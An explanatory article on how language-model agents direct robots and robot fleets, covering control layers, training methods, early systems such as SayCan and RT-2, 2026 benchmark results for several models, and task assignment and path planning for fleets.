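# Software Agents and Robot Fleets: How AI Agents Direct Robots and How Robots Train AI

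## Robots, software agents and the two ways they are being joined

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves itself or other things under the control of a computer. A software agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps on someone's behalf. The agents that now direct robots use a language model, usually one that can also read images, to choose each step, call tools and run code until the agent reaches the goal or stops without reaching it. For a long time, robots and software agents had little to do with each other. Factory robots repeated motions that engineers had programmed in advance, and language models produced text. Since about 2022, researchers and companies have been connecting them in two directions. Agents send commands to robots, and robots send back records of what happened, which engineers use to train the robots' controllers and sometimes other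 models.

### From a request to a motor current

Engadget's *Agility's Digit warehouse robot understands natural language commands thanks to AI smarts* describes a demonstration video from Agility Robotics, whose two-legged robot Digit works in warehouses. Someone asked Digit in ordinary English to find the box that matched the colour of Darth Vader's lightsaber and move it to the tallest stack at the front. Digit completed the task slowly. We can't tell from one company video how often such requests succeed, but the example is useful for tracing the steps between a sentence and a movement.

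Agility Robotics' primer *Agility and AI* divides Digit's software into three layers that run at different speeds. The slowest, cognition, works out what the task is and what steps it needs. In the box example, it works out that the lightsaber is red, finds the red box and the tallest stack, and might plan to walk to the box, pick it up, walk to the stack and put it down. A language model helps here because facts about *Star Wars* come from text, not from practice at lifting boxes. The middle layer, skills, turns "pick it up" into movements of the arms and hands, and adjusts the grip if the box weighs more than expected. The fastest layer, controls, keeps Digit upright throughout.

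The layers need an agreed format for passing commands to one another. Agility Robotics' *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes the bottom layer of Digit's stack, a small neural network (fewer than one million parameters) that coordinates the arms, legs and torso. The network takes target positions and orientations for the hands and torso from the layer above and works out the footsteps and balance itself. The targets are points in space rather than joint angles, so whoever issues them (a planning program, a language model, a person with a headset) needs no model of how Digit's joints fit together. The company also chose to specify where the robot should stand rather than how fast it should walk. A robot with a position target walks back to its place after a shove, whereas one with a speed target drifts and needs constant correction from the layer above.

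Below that, each joint has its own motor and controller. Kim, Di Carlo and colleagues describe this level of control for Mini-Cheetah, a small four-legged robot at MIT, in *Highly Dynamic Quadruped Locomotion via Whole-Body Impulse Control and Model Predictive Control* (2019). One program plans how hard the feet should push against the ground, 30 to 40 times a second. A second converts those forces into a position, a speed and a torque (turning force) for every joint, 500 times a second. The joint controllers then compare the commanded position with the measured one 40,000 times a second and correct the difference, and the motors produce the required torque by regulating their electric current. Digit's request for a red box is similarly converted into small changes in current.

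Control rates differ a good deal between robots. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, its humanoid reasons "slowly" about goals, sets joint targets 200 times a second, and handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. Figure showed the system unloading and reloading a dishwasher but, as The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out, gave no error rates or number of attempts. That omission matters less for the control rates, which are a design choice. In *HALO* (2026), where a humanoid and a person move an object together, the system plans a path once at the start, issues a movement command every half second, and runs its body controller 50 times a second. The learned controller in *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) also updates 50 times a second, and the interface between it and the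 joints runs 500 times a second. The three levels in *Hierarchical generative modelling for autonomous robots* (2023) respectively make a decision every two seconds, update stability 25 times a second, and update the joints 500 times a second.

Put together, these robots give the following rough scale:

| Layer | What it settles in the box example | Time between updates |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and plan | Which box, which stack, in what order | Seconds, or once per task |
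| Skill | Where the hands and body go next | 5 to 500 milliseconds |
| Balance and whole-body control | How to stay upright while reaching | 1 to 40 milliseconds |
| Joint control | How much current each motor gets | 0.025 to 2 milliseconds |

The boundaries between the rows are blurry, and some designs merge two rows. A fast layer doesn't wait for a slow one. In *HALO*, the body controller runs 25 times on the same command before the next command arrives. A language model, which may need seconds to answer, can direct a robot because a faster layer keeps the robot upright in the meantime. This difference in speed is also why language models have mostly stayed in the top row.

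### How a robot acquires a skill

Roboticists call the controller that turns what a robot senses into its next movement a *policy*, and it is now usually a neural network. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. A language-model agent also accepts written instructions, but it outputs a tool call or code, and something else has to move the arm. An agent can use a VLA as one of its tools, giving it the instruction "pick up the red box" and then checking a camera image to see whether the robot did so.

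The *harness* is the software that connects the agent to the robot. It gives the language model its observations, tools and limits, and runs what the model writes. If the harness has no function for opening the gripper, the agent cannot open it.

Most of the training happens in *episodes*. An episode is one attempt at a task, from a starting scene to success, failure or a time limit. Afterwards a person or a machine has to *reset* the scene, which means returning it to a usable starting state. Resetting a chess program takes no effort, but if a robot knocks over a stack of boxes, somebody has to rebuild the stack.

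The simplest way to obtain a policy is imitation learning. A person performs the task by controlling the robot remotely, which is called *teleoperation*, while a computer records what the robot senses and how the person moves it at each moment. At Agility Robotics, engineers wear virtual-reality headsets that show the view from Digit's cameras and steer the robot with two hand controllers, while the system logs camera images, joint positions and forces. A neural network then learns to reproduce the recorded movement in each recorded situation. This suits skills that are easy to show but hard to describe, such as shifting one's grip when the contents of a box slide. A well-known weakness is that small errors can lead to larger ones. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot reaching for an object. If the gripper drifts slightly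 to one side, it enters a situation that no demonstration covered, so the policy has no good movement for it and the next error is larger. One remedy is to let the policy run and have a person take over when it starts to fail. These *interventions* provide examples of the right movement in the situations where the policy goes wrong.

In reinforcement learning, the policy tries movements without being shown what to do and receives a score called a reward (for example, 1 for a stable grasp and 0 for anything else). Training makes the movements that led to high scores more likely. Many methods also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward the robot can expect from its present situation. The policy has to fail thousands of times first, which is expensive when each failure is a fall, so engineers usually train it in a *simulator*, a program that computes how a virtual robot and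 its surroundings would move. Agility Robotics trained Digit's low-level network for decades of simulated time in three or four days, and Figure used more than 200,000 simulated environments in parallel. Simulators leave out some of the effects of real contact, sensors and worn parts, and a policy can come to depend on those omissions. Both companies report that balance transfers fairly well to real hardware. Rewards on a real robot can also be wrong, because they depend on a sensor, a program, a learned model or a person to determine whether each attempt worked.

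### Commands one way, experience the other

The first of the two flows runs from agents to robots. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) compares it to the way language models already use calculators, web search and whole computers, with the robot as one more tool. Isola, who works on machine perception at MIT, contrasts this with the usual arrangement, in which each type of robot carries its own specially built model and making a machine intelligent takes deliberate engineering. An agent in the cloud is not tuned to any one body, so someone only needs to give it software access to a robot's sensors and motors, whether the robot is a humanoid, a car or a factory arm. If that works, the number of robots that a capable agent can direct could grow much faster than the number with good models of their own.

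Researchers have long objected that language models respond too slowly, reason poorly about space and lack a sound grasp of physical cause and effect. Isola thinks the newest models are starting to overcome these problems, citing a handful of recent demonstrations, but grants that robots controlled by language models still perform far worse than dedicated systems and that delay and reliability remain limits. Isola's essay is an informed forecast, and the evidence for it is thin so far.

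The second flow runs from robots to models. Every episode leaves a record that can be used in several ways. Luo and colleagues give the example of a robot that keeps missing the same grasp. An expert's correction can be added to the policy's training data. Measurements of the contact can improve a *world model*, a learned predictor of an action's results, in which the policy can then practise. A recovery that worked can be saved as a program in a library, without changing any neural network. The failure may also show that the training method itself is at fault, for instance because it collects many grasps that the robot already makes well and few of the ones it misses.

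A *fleet* is a group of robots that share a dispatcher, a model or a pool of data. One agent can send commands to many robots in the fleet, and all the others can learn from one robot's mistake.

Suppose an agent tells a warehouse robot to fetch a box and the robot's grip slips. A person takes over remotely and finishes the job. The correction is added to the fleet's training data, engineers train a new version of the picking policy, and every robot in the fleet receives the update. When the agent issues the same command in future, the skill works a little more often. The agent hasn't changed, but it can now take on plans that depend on that skill. These new tasks produce new records, so the two flows form a loop.

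Most real systems cover only part of this loop. Agility Robotics collects data at its customers' sites, but it describes sending new skills wirelessly to robots in the field as something it is building towards. Luo and colleagues report that adding data which robots gathered on their own often improves a policy modestly before the gains level off, and sometimes makes it worse. In most cases, people still decide what to collect, which records to keep and when to retrain.

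### From skill menus to coding agents

The first flow took its modern form with SayCan, a system that Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) built at Google for a one-armed wheeled robot and described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*. A language model asked for help with a spilled drink may suggest using a vacuum cleaner even if the robot doesn't have one. SayCan therefore limited the model to a fixed list of skills with short descriptions, such as "find a sponge", instead of letting it write its own commands. The model scored how likely each description was as the next step, and a value function estimated the chance that the skill would work from where the robot stood. The system multiplied the two numbers, ran the skill with the highest product, and repeated this until the best choice was "done".

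Across 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills 84% of the time and carried it out 74% of the time. In a real office kitchen, planning success fell only slightly, to 81%, while execution fell to 60%. Without the value function, planning success in the mock kitchen fell to 67%. With a weaker language model, planning fell to 70% and execution to 61%, which was early evidence that better language models would also improve robots.

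A planner that chooses from a menu of skills can move a can "a bit to the right" only if somebody has trained a skill for that. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) had the language model write a short Python program instead. The program for the can repeats a reaching movement until the can is in the gripper, closes the gripper, reads its position, adds a small amount to one coordinate, moves there and lets go. The model had learned loops and arithmetic from ordinary code, and it needed only a few examples of the robot's perception and movement functions. On long tasks with unfamiliar objects and instructions, the programs succeeded 80% of the time, against 64% for a planner that worked in plain language, according to the survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026). Perhaps more important in the long run, a person or a later agent can read the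 program, fix the line that failed and store it for reuse.

*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) removed the separate planner and trained a vision-language model to output movements directly, introducing the term "vision-language-action model". Each component of a movement (left or right, up or down, the rotation of the hand, the opening of the gripper) was divided into 256 steps, so the model could produce a movement as a short string of numbers, the same way it produces words. The model was trained on images and text from the web alongside robot demonstrations. It learned concepts from the web that the robot data lacked, and could for instance choose a rock as an improvised hammer, but its physical skills stayed within what the demonstrations had covered.

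RT-2 also included both flows on a small scale. Its robot data came from 13 robots working in an office kitchen over 17 months. The finished model was too large to run on board a robot, so it ran in a cloud service that could control several robots at once. The largest version issued one to three commands a second.

All of these results come from language models several generations old, so their success rates are very weak evidence of what an agent can do with a robot in 2026. But the design choices have lasted, and current systems still select skills, write programs or output movements, often doing all three at different layers.

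From 2023, language models also began to write material that robots learn from, such as reward functions and simulated practice tasks. Software companies were also developing *coding agents*, language-model agents that write, run and revise programs inside a code repository. Li and colleagues date the joining of these two lines of work to 2026, when researchers started to give general-purpose coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex access to robots, mostly simulated ones. Earlier systems had run a language model in a loop built for one purpose. A coding agent works with robots as it does with software, by running the program, checking what went wrong, editing the code and running it again. One system, ENPIRE, also lets coding agents rewrite the training code for physical robots, so the agent giving the commands also influences what the robots learn from them.

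## How a language-model agent controls one robot

Harnesses differ in the kind of command they accept. One accepts a torque for every motor, another a Python program, and a third an instruction such as "walk forward at half a metre per second". The same language model can fail completely with one harness and do useful work with another.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) compared these arrangements. The study, published by Claude's developer, Anthropic, tested twelve general-purpose language models from five providers on simple control problems such as balancing a pendulum, on a simulated arm doing kitchen tasks, and on simulations of two commercial robots: the four-legged Unitree Go2, which has 12 joints, and the humanoid Unitree G1, which has 29. It also included some informal runs with a real Go2.

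### Four interfaces

| Interface | What the agent receives | What it outputs | When the model has to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Joint and body readings, or camera images and gripper forces | Motor torques, or a small movement of the gripper | Before every movement |
| Writing a controller | A description of the robot's readings, and results of earlier attempts | A program that turns readings into movements | Between attempts |
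| Training a controller | A simulator, a training program and the results of earlier runs | A reward function, a network design and a training schedule | Between training runs |
| Supervising a policy | Camera images and, for an arm, the policy's proposed movement | A steering command, or a decision to accept, change or replace the proposal | Every few steps, or at every step |

In the first and last rows, the agent chooses commands while the robot works, which makes it an *agent-as-policy*. An agent that writes a program in advance for the robot to run on its own is using *code-as-policy*. The choice between them determines how much the model's slowness matters.

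Berman and colleagues averaged the normalised results into one score per model, leaving out the walking tasks that used a ready-made gait. Scores ranged from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview, and newer models generally did better. A score of 0.389 doesn't mean that 38.9% of attempts succeeded. The average also combines very different tasks, so the results for each interface are more informative.

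### Joint commands and the cost of delay

A legged robot that starts to lean has to correct the lean before it grows. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling their legged robots in real time would take about 83 commands a second, or one every 12 milliseconds. Without extended reasoning, the language models produced 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second, or one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. A robot would miss roughly 200 to 400 corrections in that time and would fall long before the next command arrived.

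The researchers paused the simulator while each model worked out its answer, to separate slowness from lack of skill. Their results for legged robots are therefore an upper bound, showing what the models might do if they answered instantly. Even so, no model got the humanoid to stand up, and Claude Opus 4.6 could keep the quadruped balanced from an upright start but couldn't get it up from the floor. Faster models alone would not fix this, because the model has to choose a dozen or more torques that work together, and a small error in one of them can topple the whole body.

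Control breaks down quickly without a pause. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a Chinese article on robot demonstrations with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, mentions an attempt to have the model control a quadruped's gait directly at 50 commands a second. It ended after five seconds because the model couldn't keep up.

Delay also matters when another controller keeps the robot balanced. In the study by Berman and colleagues, a turn with one or two camera images usually took 5 to 15 seconds. A robot walking at 1 metre a second covers 5 to 15 metres in that time, plus its stopping distance. With high reasoning settings, typical turns for two of the Claude models took 15 to 60 seconds, so the robot would cover 15 to 60 metres. If an agent sees a clear corridor and replies "keep walking", the image may be badly out of date by the time the robot acts on the reply. The harness can limit this risk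 by making each command expire after a short distance, or by having a faster program on the robot watch for obstacles.

A robot arm bolted to a table is much easier to control because it can hold still between commands without falling, and a cup on the table will usually stay put too. Berman and colleagues didn't pause the simulator for the arm, so the arm's results are closer to what a real arm would do under the same delays.

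### Moving a gripper

As with Digit, a command to an arm usually specifies where the hand should go, and a standard calculation called inverse kinematics finds the joint angles. In Berman and colleagues' kitchen tasks (for example, "put the plate on the stove"), each command had seven components describing the hand's movement and the gripper. After each movement, the model received new images and force readings from the gripper. The harness never gave the model any object's coordinates, so the model had to locate the plate from the images.

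Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5% across models. Mythos Preview had the highest, with 11 successes in 200 attempts. The models often completed part of a task. Opus 4.6 was much more likely than Opus 4 to reach the right object, touch it and grasp it, but the robot must then carry and place the object, and a failure at any step can ruin the attempt.

These numbers went out of date within a few months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, in September 2026. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) summarises an evaluation on *RoboDojo*, a simulated benchmark with 42 manipulation tasks, in which Astra controlled two-armed robots by giving target positions for the hands and outperformed all 40 published robot policies. Astra held the top place only briefly, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. The same article quotes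 a Yale doctoral student who thinks the model is "not very useful" at present, because it has to stop for seconds at a time between movements, but says its abilities have shocked people in the field.

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), an early evaluation of Astra, traces the idea of a language model giving hand positions to a 2024 system in which GPT-4 wrote out whole hand trajectories but needed separate programs to find the objects. Astra can work directly from the images. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026), the agent received only colour images, the robot's readings of its own position, and a task description that Astra had written from one recorded training episode. It had no depth measurements or camera calibration. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) found that Astra could also use depth data, demonstrations and touch readings, although how much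 they helped depended on how the harness presented them.

Success in simulation has not fully carried over to physical arms. *RoboDojo* also tested Astra on real hardware, but stopped after 33 recorded trials because the model repeatedly commanded unsafe movements that damaged the equipment. Astra also struggles with precision. According to Huxiu, it put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20. The bowl tolerates an error of a centimetre or more, while the puzzle piece has to line up closely. The hand also has to respond to contact forces as the piece meets the edge, which is hard with one command every few seconds.

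The best language models can now directly control a stationary arm in slow tasks that tolerate error, sometimes as well as specialised policies, but they are still unreliable when a task needs speed or careful contact. The claim that language models cannot control arms directly was roughly right for the models of early 2026 but is now too strong.

### Writing the controller

Having the model write a program avoids most of the delay. In Berman and colleagues' version, the model writes a Python function that takes the robot's current readings and returns the next action. The function then runs many times a second without calling the model again during the attempt.

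The difference was large for the quadruped. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all wrote programs that set motor torques and balanced the Go2 for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stable balance. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 wrote similarly strong programs, though both did far worse when choosing the torques themselves. A model may know a rule for staying upright, such as "if the body tips forward, push harder with the front legs", but be unable to do the arithmetic consistently at every step.

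Most of the programs didn't work at first. To see how models deal with an unfamiliar problem, the researchers invented *TwinFlipper*, a pinball-like game in which flippers keep a ball in the air as long as possible. Small, careful bounces keep it up much longer than hard hits. On the first try, old and new Claude models scored about the same, with Opus 4 and 4.1 very slightly ahead. The newer models pulled ahead on later tries because they made better use of their earlier mistakes.

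Only a few models ever balanced the simulated quadruped robustly on their first attempt, and relying on retries would be a drawback on a physical one. The programs also worked only in a narrow range of conditions. When the researchers varied the starting position so that the robot sometimes began on its back, Opus 4.6 never got it upright.

Good records of each failure help an agent a lot in repairing its programs. Li and colleagues describe ASPIRE, in which a coding agent writes programs for a simulated arm. Its execution engine logs every perception and control call, shows the agent images from before and after each one, and reruns the repaired program. If the gripper misses a pot's handle, for example, the agent can see that the program aimed at the centre of the pot and change that line. On a benchmark that alters the details of familiar tasks, this engine and a library of saved skills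 together raised average success from 14% to 62%. Searching over many variants of the programs added another 10 percentage points.

### Training the controller

When a movement is hard to write down as rules, an agent can use reinforcement learning to train a neural network to produce it. Berman and colleagues gave agents a graphics processor, a tool for viewing the results, and a training program that ran up to 32 copies of the simulated robot in parallel. Each agent wrote the reward function, designed the network and decided how long to train. It had an hour and a half for the simple problems and four hours for the legged robots. The trained network then controlled the robot on its own.

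Nearly all the models did worse on the simple problems this way than when they wrote a controller by hand. The agent has more decisions to get right, and it learns about a mistake only after a training run. The reward is especially hard to design. For example, if an agent rewards a robot for the height of its body to make it stand, training may produce a robot that jumps and falls over. The agent then has to notice the problem, work out which part of the reward caused it and use more of its four hours on another run.

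In *TwinFlipper*, only GPT-5.4 consistently trained a competent policy, even though it did relatively poorly through the other interfaces. GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview also trained the best policies for the legged robots. But no model got the humanoid to stand, whether it trained a network or wrote a program. Skill with one interface therefore only loosely predicts skill with another, so a safety test that covers a single interface could miss an ability that a model shows through another.

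### Steering a robot that can already walk

Most commercial quadrupeds come with a walking policy or have one available, so the agent only has to steer. It periodically receives an image from the robot's forward camera and replies with a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate, much as a person would use a joystick.

Berman and colleagues tested this in simulation with eleven tasks, including finding a marked table, getting through a maze, and returning to the start after the landmarks had disappeared. Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 at its best setting, and Opus 4.6 scored about 38 to 40 at most settings. The models could manage simple navigation but lost track of where they were. On a task with invisible walls, which requires the robot to remember where it was blocked and try another way, Opus 4.6 scored 15% and the newer Opus 4.7 only 3%. In another task, the model saw a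 map and had to give every movement command in advance. A few practice runs were enough for an L-shaped hallway, but neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 ever finished a harder course, even after twenty practice runs.

The failures on the real Go2 were similar, although the researchers made too few runs to calculate success rates. In one failure, Opus 4.6 had a camera view with a crosshair at the centre, and a small trash can stood directly ahead of the robot. The model identified the can but concluded that it was out of the way because it appeared to the left of the crosshair. The robot walked into the can, caught a leg on it and dragged it for a couple of metres before someone stopped the robot.

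In another run, the robot had to find an overturned table marked with a large blue X, about 25 feet (7.6 metres) behind its starting position. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast spotted the table's reflection in a glass door on the opposite side and sent the robot quickly towards the glass. Someone stopped this run too. The researchers also had the models steer the robot through one lap of the office corridors using vision alone. Every model failed, whatever harness it used. Some failed to detect that the robot was passing the opening to the next corridor. Others wrongly treated the first turn as complete and issued a second.

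Humanoids show a similar split between moving around and handling things. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a simulated test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Each model practises ten household and industrial tasks for five episodes each, then faces ten new scenes per task, carrying over only its own notes and code. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* explains that the models direct a G1 humanoid by writing and running code while a separate controller keeps it balanced. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. None of them got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed only five dishes in the rack. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had squeezed the box between its palms rather than gripping it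 with its fingers.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 attempts and scored 71.0 out of 100 with partial credit. GPT-6 Astra, released less than three months before the test, scored 46.1.

### Supervising an arm policy

A policy that moves an arm can assist the agent, just as a walking policy can. Berman and colleagues paired each language model with MolmoAct, a VLA that can do many of the kitchen tasks on its own. MolmoAct proposed each small movement, and the language model accepted, changed or replaced it.

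Every language model did far better with MolmoAct than when controlling the arm directly, but substantially worse than MolmoAct alone. To see why adding a capable model can hurt, suppose a VLA proposes a good movement 95 times out of 100, and a supervisor replaces ten of those 100 proposals without being able to tell good from bad. On average, it discards nine or ten movements that would have worked. A supervisor helps only if it steps in mostly when the VLA is wrong and has a better movement to offer, and the direct-control results suggest that the language models usually didn't have one.

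The measurements are consistent with this explanation. Mythos Preview, the strongest model overall, supervised worse than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on the familiar tasks because it overrode good proposals too often.

Overriding the VLA does much less harm on unfamiliar tasks. MolmoAct could not complete any of three new tasks built from the same kitchen scenes, so any success was an improvement. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 had some successes, and Mythos Preview solved a significant share. Each model had only 36 attempts, so the exact rates are uncertain. Opus 4 and 4.1 accepted the VLA's proposals about as often on tasks it couldn't do as on tasks it could. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 accepted far fewer of them on the new tasks, so they were picking up some sign that the VLA was failing, even when they had no good correction.

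It is probably best to let a competent policy finish familiar tasks without step-by-step corrections, and to use the language model only to decide when a task is beyond the policy's abilities. An agent that only chooses the task and checks the result has fewer chances to disrupt a movement the policy is performing well.

### Getting an unfamiliar robot to work

All of these tests start with a harness that somebody has already built. A person with a new robot first has to connect a computer to it, get data from its sensors and find out which commands it accepts. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) measured how much a language model helps with this work. In August 2025, eight Anthropic employees with little robotics experience split at random into two teams of four. Each team had a day to program a quadruped to fetch a beach ball, and only one team could use Claude.

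The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot. The team without Claude believed incorrect advice on the internet, gave up on the easiest method, and was still stuck at lunch, so the organisers gave it a hint.

In a near-accident the same day, the team with Claude told its robot to walk at 1 metre a second for five seconds, not realising that the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off in time. This was a human arithmetic mistake, but a language model typically takes at least about five seconds to answer a question about an image, so an agent that had ordered the same walk would probably not have seen the next picture in time to stop it.

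Claude Opus 4.1, the model that the team used, could not do the tasks alone and got stuck at the connection stage. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and no human team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt, and approved commands and the move to each new task. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes 35 seconds in total, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it. Opus 4.7 wrote 1,045 lines of code, compared with 10,309 for the team with Claude.

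The comparison is limited because each condition had only one human team and neither team included experts, so the gap between Opus 4.7 and a professional roboticist could be much smaller. The four tasks were also largely software work (connecting to a camera, reading a sensor), which is what coding agents do best. When Opus 4.7 tried to fetch the ball autonomously, it got the robot behind the ball and knocked it towards the starting point, but couldn't control it well enough to bring it back. The human teams had also failed at this, although a researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked. Fetching requires seeing how far the ball has strayed after each nudge and quickly adjusting the next, so delay and poor spatial judgement both make the task harder for the model.

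Anthropic's *Project Pilot* moved from a walking robot to a small drone. Andon Labs, which built and ran the tests, asked models to write software that would let the drone find and follow a particular person in an office. It divided the job into five parts: making a map from video, locating the drone on the map, flying between rooms, detecting the person, and following them. For each part, people working with coding agents wrote a reference solution for the models to match.

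Andon Labs tested 15 models from three developers in simulation. Claude Fable 5 did best. It matched or beat the reference on four of the five parts in at least one of ten runs, but its average run did so on only three. No model matched the reference on the map, where the best result was about 47% of the reference. On the real drone, Fable 5's software detected and followed the person better than the reference, but it couldn't fly the drone from one room to another. Errors in the map caused errors in locating and navigating, and the drone flew into a wall where the software had placed a doorway.

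The job succeeds only when all five parts work together, so better mapping alone could suddenly turn failure into success. But the tests covered only slow flight on one office floor with a few people, so they provide little evidence of how such software would perform outdoors or in a crowd.

### The same model with different access

Small additions to a harness can matter as much as a new model. Berman and colleagues gave the arm-controlling models a cursor, a red X that the model could move around the gripper camera's image to look up which object was at that point and how far away it was. Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Depth maps and object outlines, which contain much of the same information spread over a whole image, made little difference. In the walking tasks, telling the model the robot's heading in degrees helped in every configuration, while a colour-coded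 depth image didn't help and slightly hurt the stronger models. The models seem to have trouble extracting one exact number from an image, so it helps to supply the number. Allowing more reasoning before each answer changed most results very little.

A higher-level interface is not always better. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports tests that the data company Toloka ran on a real two-armed robot. When GPT-6 Astra chose from a list of preset motions by their text descriptions, it succeeded in 25% of attempts on the simpler of two tests. When it controlled the arms live from camera images, it succeeded in 90% of attempts on the harder test, compared with 30% for a conventional control program. Each live episode cost about $5. A preset motion helps only if it fits the situation, and a model that can judge positions well from images can't use that ability when it can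 only pick from a list.

The clearest example of the harness's effect comes from Robocurve, a two-person company founded in 2026 that tests AI models on physical robots. In Y Combinator's *Robocurve*, the founders claimed that Claude Fable 5 could sometimes outperform the VLA MolmoAct2 on simple tasks with real arms, though they had not yet published the full results. In a later experiment, which Laurente-Ticong describes, Robocurve asked GPT-6 Astra to stand three bottles upright with real arms. With the original controls, Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes and an average model cost of $164.34 per attempt. Robocurve then added tools that let Astra adjust the speed of movements and send several commands per answer instead of one. With the same limit on model calls, Astra succeeded in all 10 attempts, the median time fell to 4 minutes, and the average cost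 fell to $12.72. Ten attempts are too few to estimate either success rate precisely, but if Robocurve had tested only the original controls, it would have badly underestimated what Astra could do.

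## How an agent assigns and coordinates the work of many robots

An agent that directs one robot has to choose what that robot does next. With a fleet, the agent or some other program must also decide which robot does each task, when it starts and which way it travels, and then revise those decisions as robots finish early, get stuck or run low on power. Roboticists call this *orchestration*. It consists of several jobs, and language models are good at only some of them. Suppose a warehouse manager types "get the chilled medicines to bay 4 before the lorry leaves":

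| Job | What it settles in the example | What usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the request | Which boxes, and by what time | Language-model agent |
| Splitting it into tasks | Fetch each box, check its temperature, take it to the bay | Language-model agent, often with a program that checks each task |
| Assigning robots | Which robot fetches which box | Solver |
| Planning routes | Which way each robot goes, and who waits at crossings | Path-planning program |
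| Monitoring | Whether each box has arrived | Sensors and status reports, sometimes a model that looks at images |
| Replanning | What to do about a blocked aisle or a missing box | Path planner for the aisle, language-model agent for the box |

A *solver* is a program that searches for the best answer to a problem stated as numbers and constraints. It can't read the manager's message, but a language model can translate the message into that form. Language models are unreliable at comparing many combinations of robots and tasks, so many systems use the language model to translate the message and the solver to assign the robots. In some systems, the language model does both.

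### Choosing which robot does which task

In the simplest case there are as many tasks as robots. Let $c_{ij}$ be the cost of having robot $i$ do task $j$, and let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if robot $i$ gets task $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The solver chooses the values of $x_{ij}$ that

$$\text{minimise } \sum_{i}\sum_{j} c_{ij}\,x_{ij}$$

$$\text{subject to } \sum_{j} x_{ij} = 1 \text{ for every robot } i, \qquad \sum_{i} x_{ij} = 1 \text{ for every task } j.$$

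The two constraints give each robot one task and each task one robot. Here is an example with costs in minutes:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Robot B | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Robot C | 6 | 7 | 8 |

An obvious method is to repeatedly choose the remaining robot-task pair that takes the least time. Robot A gets task 1 (2 minutes), robot C gets task 2 (7 minutes) and robot B gets task 3 (9 minutes), for a total of 18 minutes. The best plan gives task 2 to A (3 minutes), task 1 to B (3 minutes) and task 3 to C (8 minutes), for a total of 14 minutes. A takes a minute longer on task 2 than on task 1, but this leaves task 1 for B, which needs at least 8 minutes for either of the other tasks.

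There are six ways to assign three tasks to three robots, one each, so a person can check them all. With ten robots and ten tasks there are about 3.6 million ways, and with twenty of each there are more than two billion billion. Standard algorithms find the best one without listing the others, which is a good reason to leave the assignment to a solver.

Now suppose that task 1 involves a crate too heavy for B to lift. The best plan within this limit takes 18 minutes. If a language-model agent leaves out the limit when preparing the problem, the solver returns the 14-minute plan and B gets stuck at the crate. The solver can't detect the mistake because its input contains no information about weight.

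The agent can also choose the wrong quantity to minimise. The 14 minutes are total working time, but the robots work in parallel, so the last one finishes after 8 minutes. Giving task 1 to A, task 2 to B and task 3 to C takes 18 minutes of total working time but also finishes after 8. That plan doesn't need B to lift the crate either, so it works just as well for a manager who only cares about catching the lorry. Someone who wants to save battery power would minimise total working time. Operators of other fleets may value the data that a task produces, as in Google's AutoRT, where language models proposed tasks for robots that were collecting training data.

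A common way to account for a robot's limits is to put a large penalty on assigning it a task it can't do. *Heterogeneous Robot Collaboration in Unstructured Environments with Grounded Generative Intelligence* (Ravichandran, Cladera and colleagues, 2025) does this in SPINE-HT, a system for mixed teams of ground robots and drones. The penalty for assigning a task to a robot is normally the distance the robot has to travel, but it is 1,000 if the robot can't do the task. The system also adds "idle" tasks, so a robot that can't do any of the available work stays where it is.

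### Keeping robots out of each other's way

The travel times in such a table depend on traffic. A trip that takes two minutes on an empty floor may take five when twenty other robots need the same aisle. Route planners usually treat the floor as a network of locations joined by permitted moves. They look for a route for every robot so that no two robots occupy the same location at once or try to swap places. Computer scientists call this problem *multi-agent pathfinding*.

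Finding the shortest route for one robot is easy. With several robots, each route limits the others, and the number of combinations grows very quickly. A real route takes many steps, and if every robot can move in four directions or wait, ten robots have about 9.8 million joint choices at each step, and a hundred robots have nearly 10<sup>70</sup>.

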